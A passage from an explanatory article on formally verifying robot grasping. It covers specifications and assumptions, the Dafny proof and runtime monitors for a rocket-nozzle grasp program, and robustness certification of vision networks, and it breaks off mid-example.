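# Verified Grasp Perception and the Limits of Verifying Robot Manipulation

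## What does it mean to verify a robot that grasps?

A grasping robot, usually an arm with a gripper and a camera, picks up objects and puts them somewhere else. Formally verifying such a robot would mean proving mathematically that its program meets a written specification for every input the specification allows. Researchers have produced such proofs for parts of grasping robots, including a program that chooses a grasp on the nozzle of a spent rocket motor. Nobody has produced one for a whole manipulation task with learned vision, physical contact and many steps. Robots still handle goods every day, kept safe and useful mostly by separately engineered stops, spare sensors, second attempts and people who step in.

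Robots still fail fairly often at grasping. *Contact-Free Grasp Stability Prediction with In-Hand Time-of-Flight Sensors* (DuFrene and Grimm, 2026) reports that 70 to 95% of grasps attempted with current grasp-prediction programs are stable. How much a proof could help depends on which part of the pick fails.

### The stages of a pick

Suppose someone asks a robot to move a mug from a table to a shelf. A typical system breaks the job into stages.

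| Stage | Receives | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the object | Colour and depth images | A point cloud: the 3D surface points that the camera measured on the mug |
| Find a grasp | The point cloud | A ranked list of gripper poses |
| Plan the motion | The best pose, the arm's present joint angles, the obstacles | A path of joint angles over time |
| Close the gripper | Open fingers around the mug | Fingers pressing on the mug |
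| Lift | A mug in the grip | A mug clear of the table and still in the grip |
| Place | A mug in the grip and a target pose | A mug at rest on the shelf and an empty gripper |

A pose is six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. *AnyPlace* (2025), a paper on learning where to put objects down, shows how a pose becomes a motion. The software cuts the target's points out of the image, ranks candidate grasps by confidence, and sends the gripper to a spot 10 centimetres short of the object. The gripper then advances in a straight line without turning. The software also discards any grasp that would leave the arm unable to reach the intended placement.

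A grasp finder gives the mug's position relative to the camera, but the arm needs that position relative to its own base, and the conversion between the two is easy to overlook. The software in *A Benchmarking Study of Vision-based Robotic Grasping Algorithms* (2025) converts the position using stored parameters of the camera and the robot. If somebody knocks the camera out of place, the gripper will close beside the mug even if every later stage works perfectly.

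Sensing, grasp finding and motion planning produce data that a program can inspect. Closing the gripper, lifting and placing have physical results, which the software can detect only through another measurement. Proofs about programs can cover the data directly, but they apply to the mug only under assumptions about how the data relate to it.

The interfaces between stages are also less uniform than a table suggests. *Towards Developing Standards and Guidelines for Robot Grasping and Manipulation Pipelines* (Zhao, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve grasp planners. Seven start from a point cloud, and the others start from depth images, a colour image or a 3D model of the object. Nine return a full six-number pose, and three return something else. Research groups tend to build their own software stack around their chosen planner, so a proof about one group's stage may not apply to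 another group's robot.

Some robots produce no intermediate grasp pose to check. They run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and other readings directly into motions. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a policy produces one motion without stating which motions would count as valid, so the only way to test it is to run it.

### Specifications, preconditions and assumptions

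A specification states precisely what a component must do. For a piece of code, it usually consists of a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which the code then guarantees when it finishes. For example, a routine that closes the gripper and lifts might have the precondition that the rim of the mug is between the open fingers, and the postcondition that the fingers hold the mug 10 centimetres above the table. The routine must achieve the postcondition every time the precondition holds, but if the rim is somewhere else, it can do anything without breaking its specification. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, requires a proof that the precondition holds at every call of a routine and that the postcondition holds at every point where the routine can return.

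An assumption is a condition that the proof takes for granted. Other code can often test a precondition before it calls a routine. An assumption may concern the friction of glazed china, which no line of code can settle. (Usage is loose here, and many authors call a component's preconditions its assumptions.)

Fan and colleagues have a language model write the specification for picking up a mug in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with uncertain quantities expressed as intervals. One condition for pinching the rim is 2μN ≥ mg, meaning that twice the friction coefficient μ times the squeezing force N must at least equal the mug's weight. If the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the mass is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, both values from their cup examples, a squeeze of 4 newtons passes, because the pads can carry 4 newtons and the heaviest mug in the interval weighs 3.92.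 But if the mug is wet and the true coefficient is 0.3, the pads can carry only 2.4 newtons. Even the lightest mug in the interval weighs 3.14 newtons, so the mug slips, although the check was correct for the assumed friction. Fan and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover whether the intervals contain the true scene, whether the arm follows its commands, or whether contact obeys the chosen laws.

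*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the general point as an implication. If a model has a property, and the assumptions hold for a particular machine in a particular place, then that machine has the property. Without the second condition, the proof still holds for the model but establishes nothing about the robot.

Writing the specification is itself difficult. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) lists knowing which properties to specify among the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. The instruction "lift the mug", for example, doesn't specify whether the coffee must stay in it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) notes that a plan can satisfy its specification even when the specification misrepresents what the person asked for.

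### How one component's guarantee becomes the next one's assumption

Suppose the vision software guarantees the mug's position to within 5 millimetres, and the arm controller guarantees to bring the gripper within 2 millimetres of its target. The chosen grasp leaves 8 millimetres of clearance on either side of the mug, so the fingers clear it even if the errors add up to 7 millimetres. The grasp finder assumes the 5-millimetre bound and does not prove it. If poor light increases the vision error to 7 millimetres, the total error can reach 9 millimetres and a finger may hit the rim, even though the grasp finder and the arm controller still meet their specifications.

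This style of argument is called assume–guarantee reasoning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as verifying each component locally, then checking at the system level that each component's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a car's emergency brake. The perception system guarantees that its distance estimate is accurate to within some error, the controller guarantees full braking whenever that distance is too short, and the brakes guarantee a certain loss of speed. A further proof may be needed to show that these three guarantees together prevent a collision.

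A proof tool can automatically check the assumptions one piece of code makes about another. According to Dafny's *Specifications*, the tool checks a routine's preconditions everywhere the program calls it, so the routine can rely on them. The light entering a camera doesn't come from calling code, so the tool has no call to check. Somebody has to state what the sensor can be trusted to deliver, and people often don't. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of software-controlled machines. Of the labels they assigned to those assumptions, 8.5% were for sensing and perception, and 53.8% were for the mathematical model.

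A robot can also close its gripper and start lifting without holding the object. In Quartey's example, a robot fetches a book. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a reachable book. Its effect is that the robot holds the book, and carrying depends on that effect. But the command to close the gripper is not evidence that the book is in it. For a robot that reviews its own work, *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) likewise states that neither a closed gripper nor a successful close command establishes that the robot holds anything. So if a planner marks "held" as true after every close command, it records a postcondition that nothing in the program guarantees.

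### Five kinds of evidence

"Verified" can refer to at least five different things in robotics, and they fail in different ways.

A proof about code covers every input that satisfies the precondition, including inputs that nobody thought to test. It stops applying if the robot runs different code from the code that was proved. This is a concern in the rocket-nozzle study, *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022), where the proof is about a Dafny model but the robot ran Python. A sound proof can also be nearly worthless if the specification is too weak. For example, a grasp finder that always answers "no grasp found" meets any specification that only forbids bad grasps.

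A certified bound is a set of values proven to contain the true value of a measured quantity, such as a box that must contain the mug's position. The proof holds only under its stated assumptions. In the braking example of Vin and colleagues, the manufacturer of the laser sensor guarantees the error bound only in air free of rain and snow. In other conditions the sensor may still give decent readings, but the bound is no longer guaranteed. A bound can also be true but too wide to use. When the intervals in LEAP grow too large, the checker cannot certify any grasp, even one that would have worked.

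Statistical guarantees allow for some failures. They have the form "the error stays below this limit in at least 95% of cases", often with a stated confidence that the 95% figure is right. One dropped mug does not refute such a claim, but a change in the kind of cases undermines it. Conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on calibration data into error bounds for new data, assumes that both come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues use this as their example of an assumption that can fail. If a robot is calibrated on china mugs and then put to work on glass ones, the guarantee no longer holds, even if its grasps are no worse. A success rate from a trial is weaker still, because it guarantees nothing about the next batch. As Quartey remarks, a high rate also does not show that the robot respected every constraint on any particular run.

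A runtime monitor is a program that checks, from the robot's messages or logs, whether a requirement is being met during a single run. Farrell and colleagues describe three possible verdicts: the run so far shows that the robot met the requirement, shows that it broke it, or leaves the question open. If the gripper has not yet squeezed too hard, the requirement "The gripper never squeezes too hard" stays open until the run ends, because the gripper could still do so. The verdict depends on accurate messages, so if a force sensor reads too low, the monitor will pass a grip that crushes a cup. A monitor may also correctly detect a violation only after the cup has cracked, so preventing the damage requires another mechanism that acts on the warning in time.

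The last kind is a certificate under a safety standard for a separately engineered safety function, such as a protective stop. Under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, for example, engineers rate such a function largely by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. A certificate for the stop does not cover whether the arm can find a mug. It also no longer supports the safety of an installation if somebody moves the arm closer to a walkway, fits a longer tool, or changes the stopping distance without redoing the assessment. Certification does not require proof at every step, either. Vin and colleagues point to civil aviation, where the structured arguments behind a certificate routinely rely on tests and manufacturers' specifications.

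These kinds of evidence can work together. Vin and colleagues built a tool that combines Lean proofs, simulation tests and manufacturers' guarantees into one argument about the whole system, and records which piece of evidence supports which claim. The result is a probability because some of the inputs are probabilities, and calling it "proved" would hide that.

Robotics papers also use "grasp verification" to mean checking whether the gripper is holding an object. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, Amargant, Hönig and Vincze (2025) do this with a neural network and the robot's head camera. Their network recognised an empty gripper as empty in 74.7% of the test images. *RoboVerify* (2026) uses "verification" for a robot agent's checks on its own actions. These checks are useful and belong with runtime monitors, but none of them is a proof.

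### Safety and task success

"The robot harms nobody" and "the robot completes the task" are separate claims. For example, a switched-off robot that was meant to deliver a mug harms nobody but doesn't complete its task. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz, 2026) builds this separation into its definition of a task, which consists of a set of motions that achieve the goal, a set of forbidden motions, and a measure of quality such as time or energy. A correct motion belongs to the first set and avoids the second.

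The scoring of LEAP on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, shows the same tension in a working system. The robot moved only when Lean had certified the plan, and it completed 73.8% of its attempts. Fan and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if no plan passed the check, even though refusing to move is often the cautious choice. The 73.8% is therefore not the rate at which certified plans succeed.

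"Safety" was the most common guarantee in the survey by Li and colleagues, at 27% of the labels. There it means that the system stays within a set of permitted states, which may have nothing to do with people. The conditions in LEAP concern the goal, the physics and the robot's own limits, so a plan can satisfy all of them with somebody's hand in the way, unless the specification includes the hand.

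A scanner that detects a person and a circuit that stops the arm can protect that hand even when the vision software is completely wrong, which is why engineers build and rate those parts separately. Completing the task requires the camera, the grasp, the motion and the contact all to work, and the evidence that they will is mostly statistical. Some task failures are also safety failures. A dropped kettle of boiling water can injure someone, and a stop circuit does little to prevent that. Safety can also conflict with the task. In the rocket-nozzle study, the arm's safety mode would not allow the 30-centimetre pull that the task required, and Farrell and colleagues lowered the requirement to 20 centimetres.

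## What was proved about the program that finds a grasp on a rocket nozzle?

Launch leftovers, such as spent rocket stages, make up about 18% of the catalogued debris in orbit. A spacecraft with a robot arm could catch a spent stage and pull it in. The nozzle is a sensible place to grip because it is sturdy, has a distinctive curve, and is found on most rocket bodies and spacecraft. In 2019 Mavrakis and Gao published a program that finds a grasp on a nozzle from a depth camera's point cloud. Farrell and colleagues began verifying it when the Python code was almost finished. They wrote 20 requirements for the robot, proved that a model of the program meets some of them, and checked others against recordings of the robot at work.

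### How the program chooses a grasp

The program gets from a point cloud to a grasp in seven steps.

1. **Depth threshold.** It deletes every point farther from the camera than a fixed distance. The nozzle should be all that remains, provided that the camera faces it and that it sticks out from the body behind.
2. **Downsampling.** It divides space into small cubes (voxels) and replaces the points in each cube with their average, which leaves fewer points in roughly the same shape.
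3. **Outlier filter.** It deletes any point that has too few neighbours within a set radius, since such a point is probably noise.
4. **Smoothness.** For each point, it computes the zero moment shift, which is the offset between the point and the average position of its neighbours. A small shift means a smooth surface.
5. **Clustering.** It describes each point by four numbers, the three coordinates and the scaled size of the shift, and groups points with similar numbers. Each group is a patch of nozzle that the fingers might hold.
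6. **Principal component analysis.** For each patch, it finds three perpendicular axes, starting with the direction in which the points spread most. On a nearly flat patch, the axis of least spread points straight out of the surface. The axes give the gripper its orientation.
7. **Selection.** It scores the resulting poses and returns the best one.

A row of five points, 1 millimetre apart, shows how the smoothness measure works. With a radius of 2 millimetres, the neighbours of the middle point average out to the middle point, so its shift is zero. The point at the end of the row has neighbours on one side only, so its shift is 1 millimetre, the distance to their average (counting the point itself). Points on the rim of a nozzle also have neighbours on one side only, so the clustering tends to separate them from the smooth wall.

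The program selects the final grasp based on reach and placement. The fingers should be at least 1 centimetre from the nozzle's edge, and their angle to the surface should be between −20 and 20 degrees. The program does not consider how hard the fingers press.

### The depth filter in Dafny

Farrell and colleagues rewrote the program by hand in Dafny, partly because Dafny code looks much like Python. Dafny turns a routine, called a method, and its contract (the preconditions and postconditions) into logical formulas, which an automatic prover, Z3, then tries to prove.

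A loop over a point cloud may run ten times or a million times, and Z3 can't check every possible number of passes. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and is still true after every pass. Once Dafny has proved both facts, it can use the invariant to reason about the state in which the loop ends. The programmer may also have to name a quantity that shrinks with each pass, such as the number of points left to examine, to prove that the loop stops.

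The method `removeDepth` models the depth threshold. It takes a point cloud and a threshold, and its precondition is that the cloud contains at least one point. Dafny cannot create an array of unknown size, so the method counts the points that are near enough, creates an array of that size, and copies those points into it.

Take five made-up points and a threshold of 1 metre. The counting loop goes through them as follows.

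| Points examined | Depth of the latest point | Near points counted | What the invariants establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | No point so far is near |
| 1 | 1.40 m | 0 | No point so far is near |
| 2 | 0.62 m | 1 | Some point so far is near, and some point is not |
| 3 | 0.65 m | 2 | The same |
| 4 | 1.45 m | 2 | The same |
| 5 | 0.70 m | 3 | The same, now for the whole cloud |

Another invariant is that the count stays between zero and the size of the cloud. After the last pass, the method copies the three near points into a new array of length three.

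The contract guarantees four properties of the output. The output contains at least one point, it is no larger than the input, and if the two have the same size, they are identical. It also occupies newly allocated memory, which matters because the next filter takes the output as its input.

None of these guarantees involves the threshold. A replacement for `removeDepth` that kept only the first point of any cloud would satisfy the contract, even though on the five points above it would return the one at 1.40 metres, which belongs to the background. The actual method filters by depth, and the invariants in its counting loop refer to the threshold. But Dafny verifies calls to the method using only its contract, so the proof of the rest of the program can assume only that the returned cloud is non-empty and of acceptable size.

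To guarantee a non-empty result, Farrell and colleagues also changed what the method does. If the spacecraft stops too far away and all five points lie beyond 1 metre, filtering would leave nothing. They added a branch that returns a copy of the unfiltered cloud in this case, which their first version of the proof, from 2020, did not have. This passes Dafny's checks, but the later steps then look for a grasp in a cloud that still includes the background. Returning an error message would arguably have been better.

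The method that runs all three filters has the same kind of contract. In plain English, its requirement, R1.4, is that preprocessing "shall return a filtered point cloud". The formal version requires only that the output is non-empty and no larger than the input, so a method that filtered nothing would pass. Work on this contract also exposed a missing requirement. The proof needed a precondition that the voxel size is positive, because downsampling divides by it.

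### Choosing the best score

The contract of `selectOptimalGrasp` is much stronger. The method takes a list of grasps and a list of scores. Each score contains an area score (1 if the patch is large enough), an angle score, and the position of its grasp in the list. The preconditions are that neither list is empty, that there are at least as many scores as grasps, and that every score refers to a grasp that exists. The postcondition is that the returned grasp comes from the list and has the smallest angle score.

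Suppose four grasps have angle scores of 14, 6, 9 and 11. The method goes through the scores and keeps the smallest so far in a variable, `minscore`. The loop needs the invariant that `minscore` is the smallest angle score among those examined. This is true after the first score, when `minscore` is 14, and after the second, when 6 replaces 14. It remains true after 9 and 11, which leave `minscore` at 6. When the loop ends, it has examined every score, so the invariant implies the postcondition that `minscore` is the smallest score in the list.

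This rules out mistakes that a test could miss. If the programmer had stopped the loop one score early, it would still pass a test on the scores 14, 6, 9 and 11, because the best score, 6, isn't last. On 14, 9, 11 and 6, it would wrongly return the grasp that scored 9. Dafny would reject the faulty loop without testing it on either list, because the invariant would cover all but the last score when the loop ended.

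The method `findoptimalgrasp`, which computes the grasps and scores and then calls `selectOptimalGrasp`, has a still weaker guarantee. Its contract guarantees only that the grasp it returns is one it computed, and that it sets a warning flag if it computed none. If grasps exist but none has an ideal score, the method returns the first grasp in the list.

Suppose the angle score is the number of degrees by which the fingers are turned, and the program finds three grasps at 48, 35 and 41 degrees, all over the 20-degree limit. `findoptimalgrasp` would return the 48-degree grasp, the worst of the three, without setting the flag, and it would still meet its contract. But requirement R1.5.1 includes the 20-degree limit in its definition of the best grasp, and R1.6 requires an error message if no best grasp exists, so read literally, they require the robot to report an error here. Dafny proved a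 narrower version of R1.6, in which the warning is required only when the list is empty.

### What the proof leaves out

Dafny proved every formula automatically, but the program was translated from Python by hand, and nothing checks that the translation is faithful. Farrell and colleagues say they verified two of the requirements on the algorithm's pseudocode.

The three filters are a particular weak point in the translation. In Python they are calls to library functions, which Dafny doesn't have, so Farrell and colleagues wrote simplified stand-ins. An ordinary library filter returns an empty cloud when no point qualifies. If the Python filter does this, it differs from the model in the same case that required an extra branch in the proof.

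Another difference is that Dafny's real numbers are exact, whereas Python rounds its floating-point numbers. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, while in Dafny the two are equal, so comparing a depth with a threshold can give different results in the model and on the robot. Depth cameras also commonly mark a missing reading as "not a number", a floating-point value with no counterpart among the reals. The model cannot represent these inputs, and a proof is supposed to cover even rare ones, though one stray point will rarely spoil a grasp.

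Even a perfect translation would not show whether the gripper can hold the nozzle. *On-Orbit Robotic Grasping of a Spent Rocket Stage* (2021) studies that question on the same kind of nozzle. Its stability measure depends on the curvature at the contact, the materials, the force of the fingers and the mass of the target. Grasps tended to be more stable when the grip was stronger or the target lighter, and in the experiments they could hold as long as the arm pulled slowly. The contract of `selectOptimalGrasp` includes none of these quantities and defines "optimal" only as having the smallest angle score.

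Real debris is also less convenient than a laboratory nozzle. Mavrakis, in *Capturing Spent Rocket Bodies with Robots*, a policy brief, points out that there are few images of spent rockets in orbit, and that their materials can be unknown because many of the manufacturers no longer exist. The brief, which Durham University published, also warns that soot may remain in the nozzle cone and come loose when something disturbs it. A robot would have to estimate how fast the stage is tumbling, too. The proof assumes a non-empty point cloud and has nothing to offer on whether the cloud resembles the nozzle. (Guarantees for vision are a separate problem.)

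### How much harder the full specification is

Stronger contracts cost a great deal more work, and there is some unusually direct evidence of this for the downsampling step. VerifyThis, a competition in which teams try to prove programs correct against the clock, used that step as its first challenge in 2022. VerifyThis' *Downsampling a Point Cloud* (2022) contains the pseudocode and five properties to prove:

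1. The program never reads or writes outside its own memory.
2. It terminates.
3. The output has no more points than the input.
4. The output lies within the same range as the input.
5. The output is a correct downsampled version of the input.

Even memory safety, the first property, takes care to prove. The pseudocode calculates the number of cubes along each axis by dividing the cloud's width by the cube size and rounding up. It then assigns each point to a cube by dividing and rounding down. For points at 0, 1 and 2 centimetres and cubes of 1 centimetre, it creates two cubes, numbered 0 and 1, but assigns the last point to cube 2, which doesn't exist. This almost never happens with random coordinates, so tests could easily miss it, but nobody can prove memory safety until the bug is fixed. The challenge sheet includes a warning that the programs may contain bugs.

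The fifth property is harder to prove. Someone must first define "correct", which presumably means that each occupied cube yields exactly one point, the average of the input points in that cube, and that empty cubes yield nothing. The prover must then track sums and counts through one loop over the points and three nested loops over the cubes.

Farrell, Lammich and colleagues report in *VerifyThis 2022 Program Verification Competition* that 17 teams submitted solutions to the challenge, which had a two-hour limit. The best score was two properties out of five, which three teams reached, mostly by working on memory safety and termination. Nobody proved the fourth or fifth property. No first challenge in the competition's history had a lower rate of complete solutions. One of the organisers had already proved the first four properties in the nozzle study, but not the fifth. Farrell and colleagues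 attribute the teams' low scores to the short time limit as well as to the tools, so the scores don't show that the fifth property can't be proved. They do help explain why the nozzle study settled for contracts about size.

Part of the obstacle was labour, which AI has since reduced. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2022 that finding the right invariants often takes an experienced Dafny user. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models' success rate at pure Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% within a year. When the models also had to write the program from a formal specification, they succeeded on 82% of the Dafny problems.

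In those tasks, somebody else had supplied the specification. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gave models the plain-language tasks from the VerifyThis competitions of 2011 to 2024 and asked for specification, program and proof together. The best model passed 3.6% of the tasks on its first attempt and 9.4% after seeing its error messages. These were models of early 2025, and today's would surely do far better. A task counted as passed when the verification tool reported no errors, and only the model judged whether its specification matched the task. A contract as loose as the one for `removeDepth` could therefore have passed. As proofs become easier to produce, the choice of specification matters more, because it becomes the main place where a human mistake can go unnoticed.

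### Twenty requirements

Farrell and colleagues wrote the requirements in FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. A FRET requirement is a sentence in restricted English that must name a component and a response, joined by "shall", and may add a scope, a condition and a timing. One of the 20 requirements is that the service vehicle "shall always satisfy" a formula that is true only when its position differs from the target's. FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at which times, and draws a diagram of the sentence's meaning.

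The 20 requirements fall into four groups according to what happened to them. Two of them, R1.3.2 and R1.4, were both proved and monitored.

| Treatment | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Proved about the Dafny model | R1.3.2, the point cloud is not empty; R1.4, preprocessing returns a filtered cloud; R1.5, the program returns the best grasp if one exists; R1.5.1, the best grasp meets the edge and angle criteria; R1.5.2, the program generates several candidates; R1.6, it reports an error if there is no best grasp |
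| Monitored | R1.3.1, maximum camera resolution; R1.3.2 and R1.4 again; R1.8, the arm captures the target at the chosen pose; R1.9, pulling distance; R2.1, vehicle and target are never in the same position; R2.2, contact happens only at the chosen pose; R2.3, grip force |
| Neither proved nor monitored | R1.1, the camera is at least 0.5 metres from the target; R1.2, the target is motionless before contact; R1.7, the controller moves the arm to the grasp |
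| Covered only through related requirements | R1, grasp the target and draw it closer; R1.3, the camera returns a valid cloud; R2, no collision; R2.2.1 and R2.2.2, details of permitted contact |

Even in the first row, "proved" needs some qualification, because R1.3.2 is an assumption about the camera. The Dafny methods require a non-empty point cloud and guarantee that filtering keeps it non-empty. The monitor has to check whether the camera delivered a non-empty cloud.

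Farrell and colleagues met the three requirements in the third row by arrangement or inspection. They placed the camera half a metre from the target and gave the target no initial velocity, though they note that a deployed system would need some way to find out whether its target was moving. The whole capture depends on the arm reaching the grasp, which they checked by physical testing and by eye.

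Several of the formal requirements are weaker than their English versions. "Several candidate grasping points" became a list whose length is at least zero, which is true of every list. The Dafny model is slightly stronger, but `selectOptimalGrasp` still requires only at least one grasp. The formal collision requirement is also weaker because it treats each spacecraft's position as a single point, and two spacecraft can collide while those points are still a metre apart. In the experiments, Farrell and colleagues tracked the distance from each of the arm's joints to the grasping point. This is better, but a link between two joints could still hit another part of the nozzle.

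Timing caused a subtler mismatch. In their 2025 retrospective on four projects that used FRET, Farrell and colleagues count 17 of the 20 nozzle requirements as having either no explicit timing or the timing "eventually", and explain that FRET treats a missing timing as "eventually". Read literally, R1.3.2 would only require the camera to deliver a non-empty cloud once. Its monitor enforces the sensible reading, that the cloud is never empty. People had to make that correction themselves when they built the monitors by hand from the FRET requirements and the Dafny specifications.

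### A monitor as an automaton

The robot's components exchange messages through ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software libraries for robots. ROSMonitoring is a framework that adds monitors to ROS systems. The user lists the message channels to watch in a configuration file, and the framework generates a program that intercepts messages on those channels and passes them to a separate program, the oracle. The oracle checks the messages against a formal property and returns a verdict.

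The monitor for R1.8 checks that the gripper is near the chosen pose whenever it has grasped the target. The monitor is an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state when an event arrives.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied so far | No grasp | Satisfied so far |
| Satisfied so far | Grasp | Not satisfied so far |
| Satisfied so far | End of run | Satisfied for good |
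| Not satisfied so far | Gripper near the chosen pose | Satisfied so far |
| Not satisfied so far | Gripper not near it, or end of run | Violated for good |

Suppose a log contains the events "no grasp", "no grasp", "grasp", "near" and "end". The monitor stays in its first state for two events, changes to "not satisfied so far" at the grasp, returns to its first state when the gripper is found to be in the right place, and ends with a verdict of satisfied. If the fourth event had been "not near", the verdict would have been a violation, and no later event could have changed it.

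The automaton is simple enough to check by eye. The main difficulty is deciding what "near" means. The related requirement R2.2.2 allows "some margin of error" without giving a number, so somebody has to choose a distance, and a larger distance makes the monitor's check looser.

Farrell and colleagues ran all the monitors on log files after the robot had finished. The monitors would give the same verdicts during a run, but verdicts reached afterwards come too late to stop anything. They think moving to live monitoring would be simple, but they left the question of what the robot should do after a warning for later work.

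### In simulation and on the testbed

The simulation modelled a 500-kilogram service vehicle and a 9-kilogram target in zero gravity. The target was based on a family of small rocket motors. The vehicle had a six-jointed arm, a two-fingered gripper and a depth sensor. The arm moved to a pose 30 centimetres short of the grasp, advanced, closed the gripper and pulled the target towards the vehicle. All the monitored requirements held throughout.

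The physical testbed at the University of Surrey uses two industrial arms. One represents the service vehicle and rides on a 2-metre track. The other carries the target and moves it as if it were weightless. *On-Orbit Robotic Grasping of a Spent Rocket Stage* explains that a sensor measures the force on the target, a physics engine computes how a floating object would respond, and the arm performs that motion. The simulated gripper had force sensors in its fingertips, but the real gripper's software estimates the force from its motor current, so the monitor for R2.3 could be no more accurate than that estimate.

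Two requirements that had passed in simulation failed on the hardware. R2.3 required a grip force of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. Based on experiments, Farrell and colleagues changed the requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons. For R1.9, which concerns the pull that the arm's safety mode cut short, they widened the range from 0.3–0.5 to 0.2–0.5.

The 2022 paper uses inconsistent units for that pull. The table of requirements uses metres, but the discussion of the change uses centimetres, and the paper describes a logged value of 0.301 as about 0.3 centimetres. Metres are almost certainly right, because a pull of 3 millimetres would hardly count as drawing the target closer, and the later poster by Farrell and colleagues also uses metres. The error doesn't affect the Dafny proof, which doesn't cover pulling, but a monitor compares numbers without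 units, so it wouldn't detect such an error.

After these changes, the testbed also met its requirements. The changes were reasonable, because 180 newtons was the gripper's maximum force and so was never a realistic minimum. The monitors exposed this problem. But the testbed passed partly because the requirements had been fitted to it. The grip that the target needs depends on its mass, its surface and the speed of the pull, so a range found on one testbed may not suit a rocket stage in orbit.

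Farrell and colleagues also injected a fault by reducing the grip force to 40 newtons, and the target slipped out of the fingers during the pull. The monitors for grip force and pulling distance both flagged the run, about 134 seconds after the robot had first detected the grasp. In the log, the low-force event comes right before the event reporting that the robot no longer held the target, so a live monitor would have had little time to act on the warning.

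This test used one fault, injected by the same people who wrote the monitors. It shows that the monitors can detect a weak grip, but not how many other faults they would catch. The run also shows a limit of the proof. The Dafny model concerns which grasp the program selects, and a correct selection is equally correct at a grip force of 40 newtons or 180, so the proof remained valid even in the run that lost the target.

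### Why the work was feasible

Robotics teams often leave verification until the end, which usually makes it harder. Farrell and colleagues say it still worked here because the system was modular. They began by describing the architecture in AADL, a language for specifying hardware and software components and the data that flow between them. The original program handled preprocessing and the grasp search in a single unit, and describing the architecture led them to split it in two. They could then give each half its own requirements and monitor the filtered cloud passed between them. A learned policy would have no comparable place to split. Farrell and colleagues think that how far the approach can scale to a more complex robot depends mainly on how modular that robot is, and verifying whole modular robots brings further problems.

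Having a working robot also helped, because Farrell and colleagues could run it to look for cases that broke a requirement, then correct either the requirement or the model. Without the hardware, they would not have learned from the monitors that the required 180 newtons was too high.

In their 2025 retrospective, Farrell and colleagues describe FRET as useful for talking to engineers, who found that its diagrams helped them see their own system differently. They are more reserved about how the tools fit together. FRET can translate requirements automatically for some other verification tools, but the translations into Dafny and monitors were manual. Farrell and colleagues hope for a more systematic method with a firmer basis in logic.

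They also point out that the hierarchy of requirements is informal. A user can make any requirement the parent of any other, and FRET doesn't check that the two are related, let alone that the children together imply the parent. In the nozzle requirements, for example, grip force (R2.3) is filed under R2, the requirement not to collide with the target. But the run at 40 newtons violated R1, the requirement to grasp the target and draw it closer, and R1 has no child requirement about force.

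## What can be guaranteed about an object's position from a camera image?

The proof about the nozzle program starts from a point cloud and assumes that the cloud resembles the nozzle. Proving that a camera and its software report an object's true position is harder, because someone must first specify what a correct report is. The depth filter's specification could be a formula about coordinates, but nobody can write a formula that is true of every image that shows a mug and false of all others. A mug can produce countless different grids of brightness values, depending on its shape, its glaze, the light and whatever stands in front of it. Engineers train neural networks on examples because they have no such formula, so they also have no specification against which to prove the networks correct.

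### Small changes to one image

Work on verifying neural networks has therefore concentrated on a narrower property, local robustness (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026, *Perception with Guarantees*). A vision network is locally robust around a given image if its answer stays nearly the same when the input differs only slightly from that image. This property is attractive because it can be specified without defining what a mug is. Once a person has confirmed what one photo shows, the specification can require the same answer for every image close to it.

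*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to software that estimates the pose of a parked airplane from an overhead photo. Like much pose software, it works in two steps. A neural network finds 23 keypoints, fixed spots on the aircraft whose 3D positions come from a model. A geometric routine then computes the pose that would put all those spots where the network found them.

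The proof needs a set of allowed images. Luo and colleagues take the original photo and several altered copies, such as a darker one or one with motion blur, and allow every blend of them. With one darker copy, for example, the set contains every level of darkness between the two photos. This imitates real disturbances better than changing every pixel independently, since a passing cloud darkens many pixels together.

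The user states how far the estimated pose may drift, say by 1 metre. Luo and colleagues convert this limit into a pixel tolerance for each keypoint, with looser tolerances for keypoints that have little influence on the pose. They then divide the image into patches and treat each patch as a category, so that existing tools for image classifiers can check whether any allowed blend moves a keypoint into a different patch.

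The blends capture changes in brightness and contrast exactly, but not movement of the airplane or changes of viewpoint, which a robot constantly encounters. The conversion from pose to pixels is also a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as the errors grow, and the method assumes that the network's output for each keypoint forms a symmetric peak.

A more basic limitation is that the proof covers one photo whose correct answer is already known. On its next pick, a robot takes a new photo that nobody has labelled. Proving local robustness for that photo would show that the network's answer is stable, but the answer could still be wrong.

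### Working backwards from the pose

We can calculate what a flat sign of known shape looks like from a given pose, but nobody can define which images show a mug. Ladner and colleagues use the calculation for signs as their specification. Given a photo, they look for every pose that could have produced it.

Suppose the corner of a sign is 0.1 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, and only its distance is unknown. With Ladner and colleagues' camera settings, the corner appears in image column 320 + 53.3/d, where d is the distance in metres. At 1 metre, that is column 373.

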